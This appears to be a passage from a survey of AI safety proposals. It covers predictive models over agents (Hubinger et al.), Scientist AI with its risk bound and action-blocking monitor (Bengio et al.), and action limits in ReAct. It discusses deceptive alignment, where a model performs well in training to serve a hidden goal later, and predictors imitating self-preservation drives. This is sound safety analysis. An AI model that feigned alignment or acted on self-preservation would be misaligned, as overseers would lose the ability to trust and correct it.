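Some AI safety proposals would keep powerful models as predictors and avoid training them to act. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt supplies part of the camera's output, and the model predicts the rest. For example, someone could give the model the start of a research report and read its prediction of what skilled human researchers would write.

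They think training is more likely to produce an honest predictor than a safe agent. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal performs well in training only to serve that goal later. The risk is greater when the intended goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences, because training may then find a simpler goal more easily. Predicting the next token is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears because the model must also learn exactly which data source to predict.

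Hubinger and colleagues rule out turning the model into an agent, but they accept chain-of-thought reasoning if the model is predicting a trustworthy human reasoner. They consider predicting another AI system dangerous because that system might have harmful aims. ReAct's prompts roughly met the requirement for a human reasoner, since people wrote the examples. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the base models were continuing an AI system's work, the case Hubinger and colleagues warn about. Even a prompt written by a person could lead a newer model to predict an AI system if the prompt's format resembles the agent logs in the pretraining data.

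Leaving out all agentic training therefore doesn't prevent agentic use. Anyone who can sample from the model can write a loop around it, so the proposal depends on controlling prompts and access as well as training. It also depends on predictors being competitive with agents. Hubinger and colleagues expect predictors to match agents up to the level of a group of very capable people, but they see a serious problem with long chains of reasoning, because the best way for a model to divide up a task may differ from a person's.

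Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a response to janus, includes the argument that a pure predictor is nothing to worry about, but one further trained with human feedback may be, because it simulates an agent that could have dangerous goals. Tool-use prompting blurs this distinction, since a prompt alone can also produce a simulated agent. Training with human feedback would mainly make the agent more consistent and harder to replace by changing the prompt.

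Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more worried about ordinary pretraining in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think a model that learns to imitate human writing may plausibly also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would instead treat most text as evidence that someone made a claim, and separately estimate whether the claim is true. Its training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

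They give an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small, but the limit is only as reliable as that argument.

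Scientist AI still allows for agents, but any agency would come from separate code that people can inspect. The predictor would estimate the risk of harm from each proposed action, and the system would block the action if the risk were too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of agent software that proposes installing a software patch. This resembles SayCan, where a separate estimate could overrule the language model's choice, but SayCan estimated whether a skill would succeed, not whether it would do harm.

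Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent, and their proof doesn't cover the safety of such agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of Scientist AI, also considers how the system might become agentic, because someone modifies it or by accident.

### Limiting what the system can do

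Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to the outside world might look up private or inappropriate information or take harmful actions. They asked researchers to be aware of these risks before designing more extensive experiments.

The ReAct experiments limited risk through the choice of websites and actions. Neither Wikipedia nor WebShop contained private information, and the model had no action for editing a page or placing a real order.

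These limits work the same way whether the model is copying an exemplar or pursuing a goal, and whether or not it has had agentic training. They are easiest to apply when there are few actions and each is harmless, as in ReAct's Wikipedia tests. Code as Policies is harder to restrict this way because a program can combine permitted movements into a harmful one, and the system's safety check covers only certain risky pieces of code.
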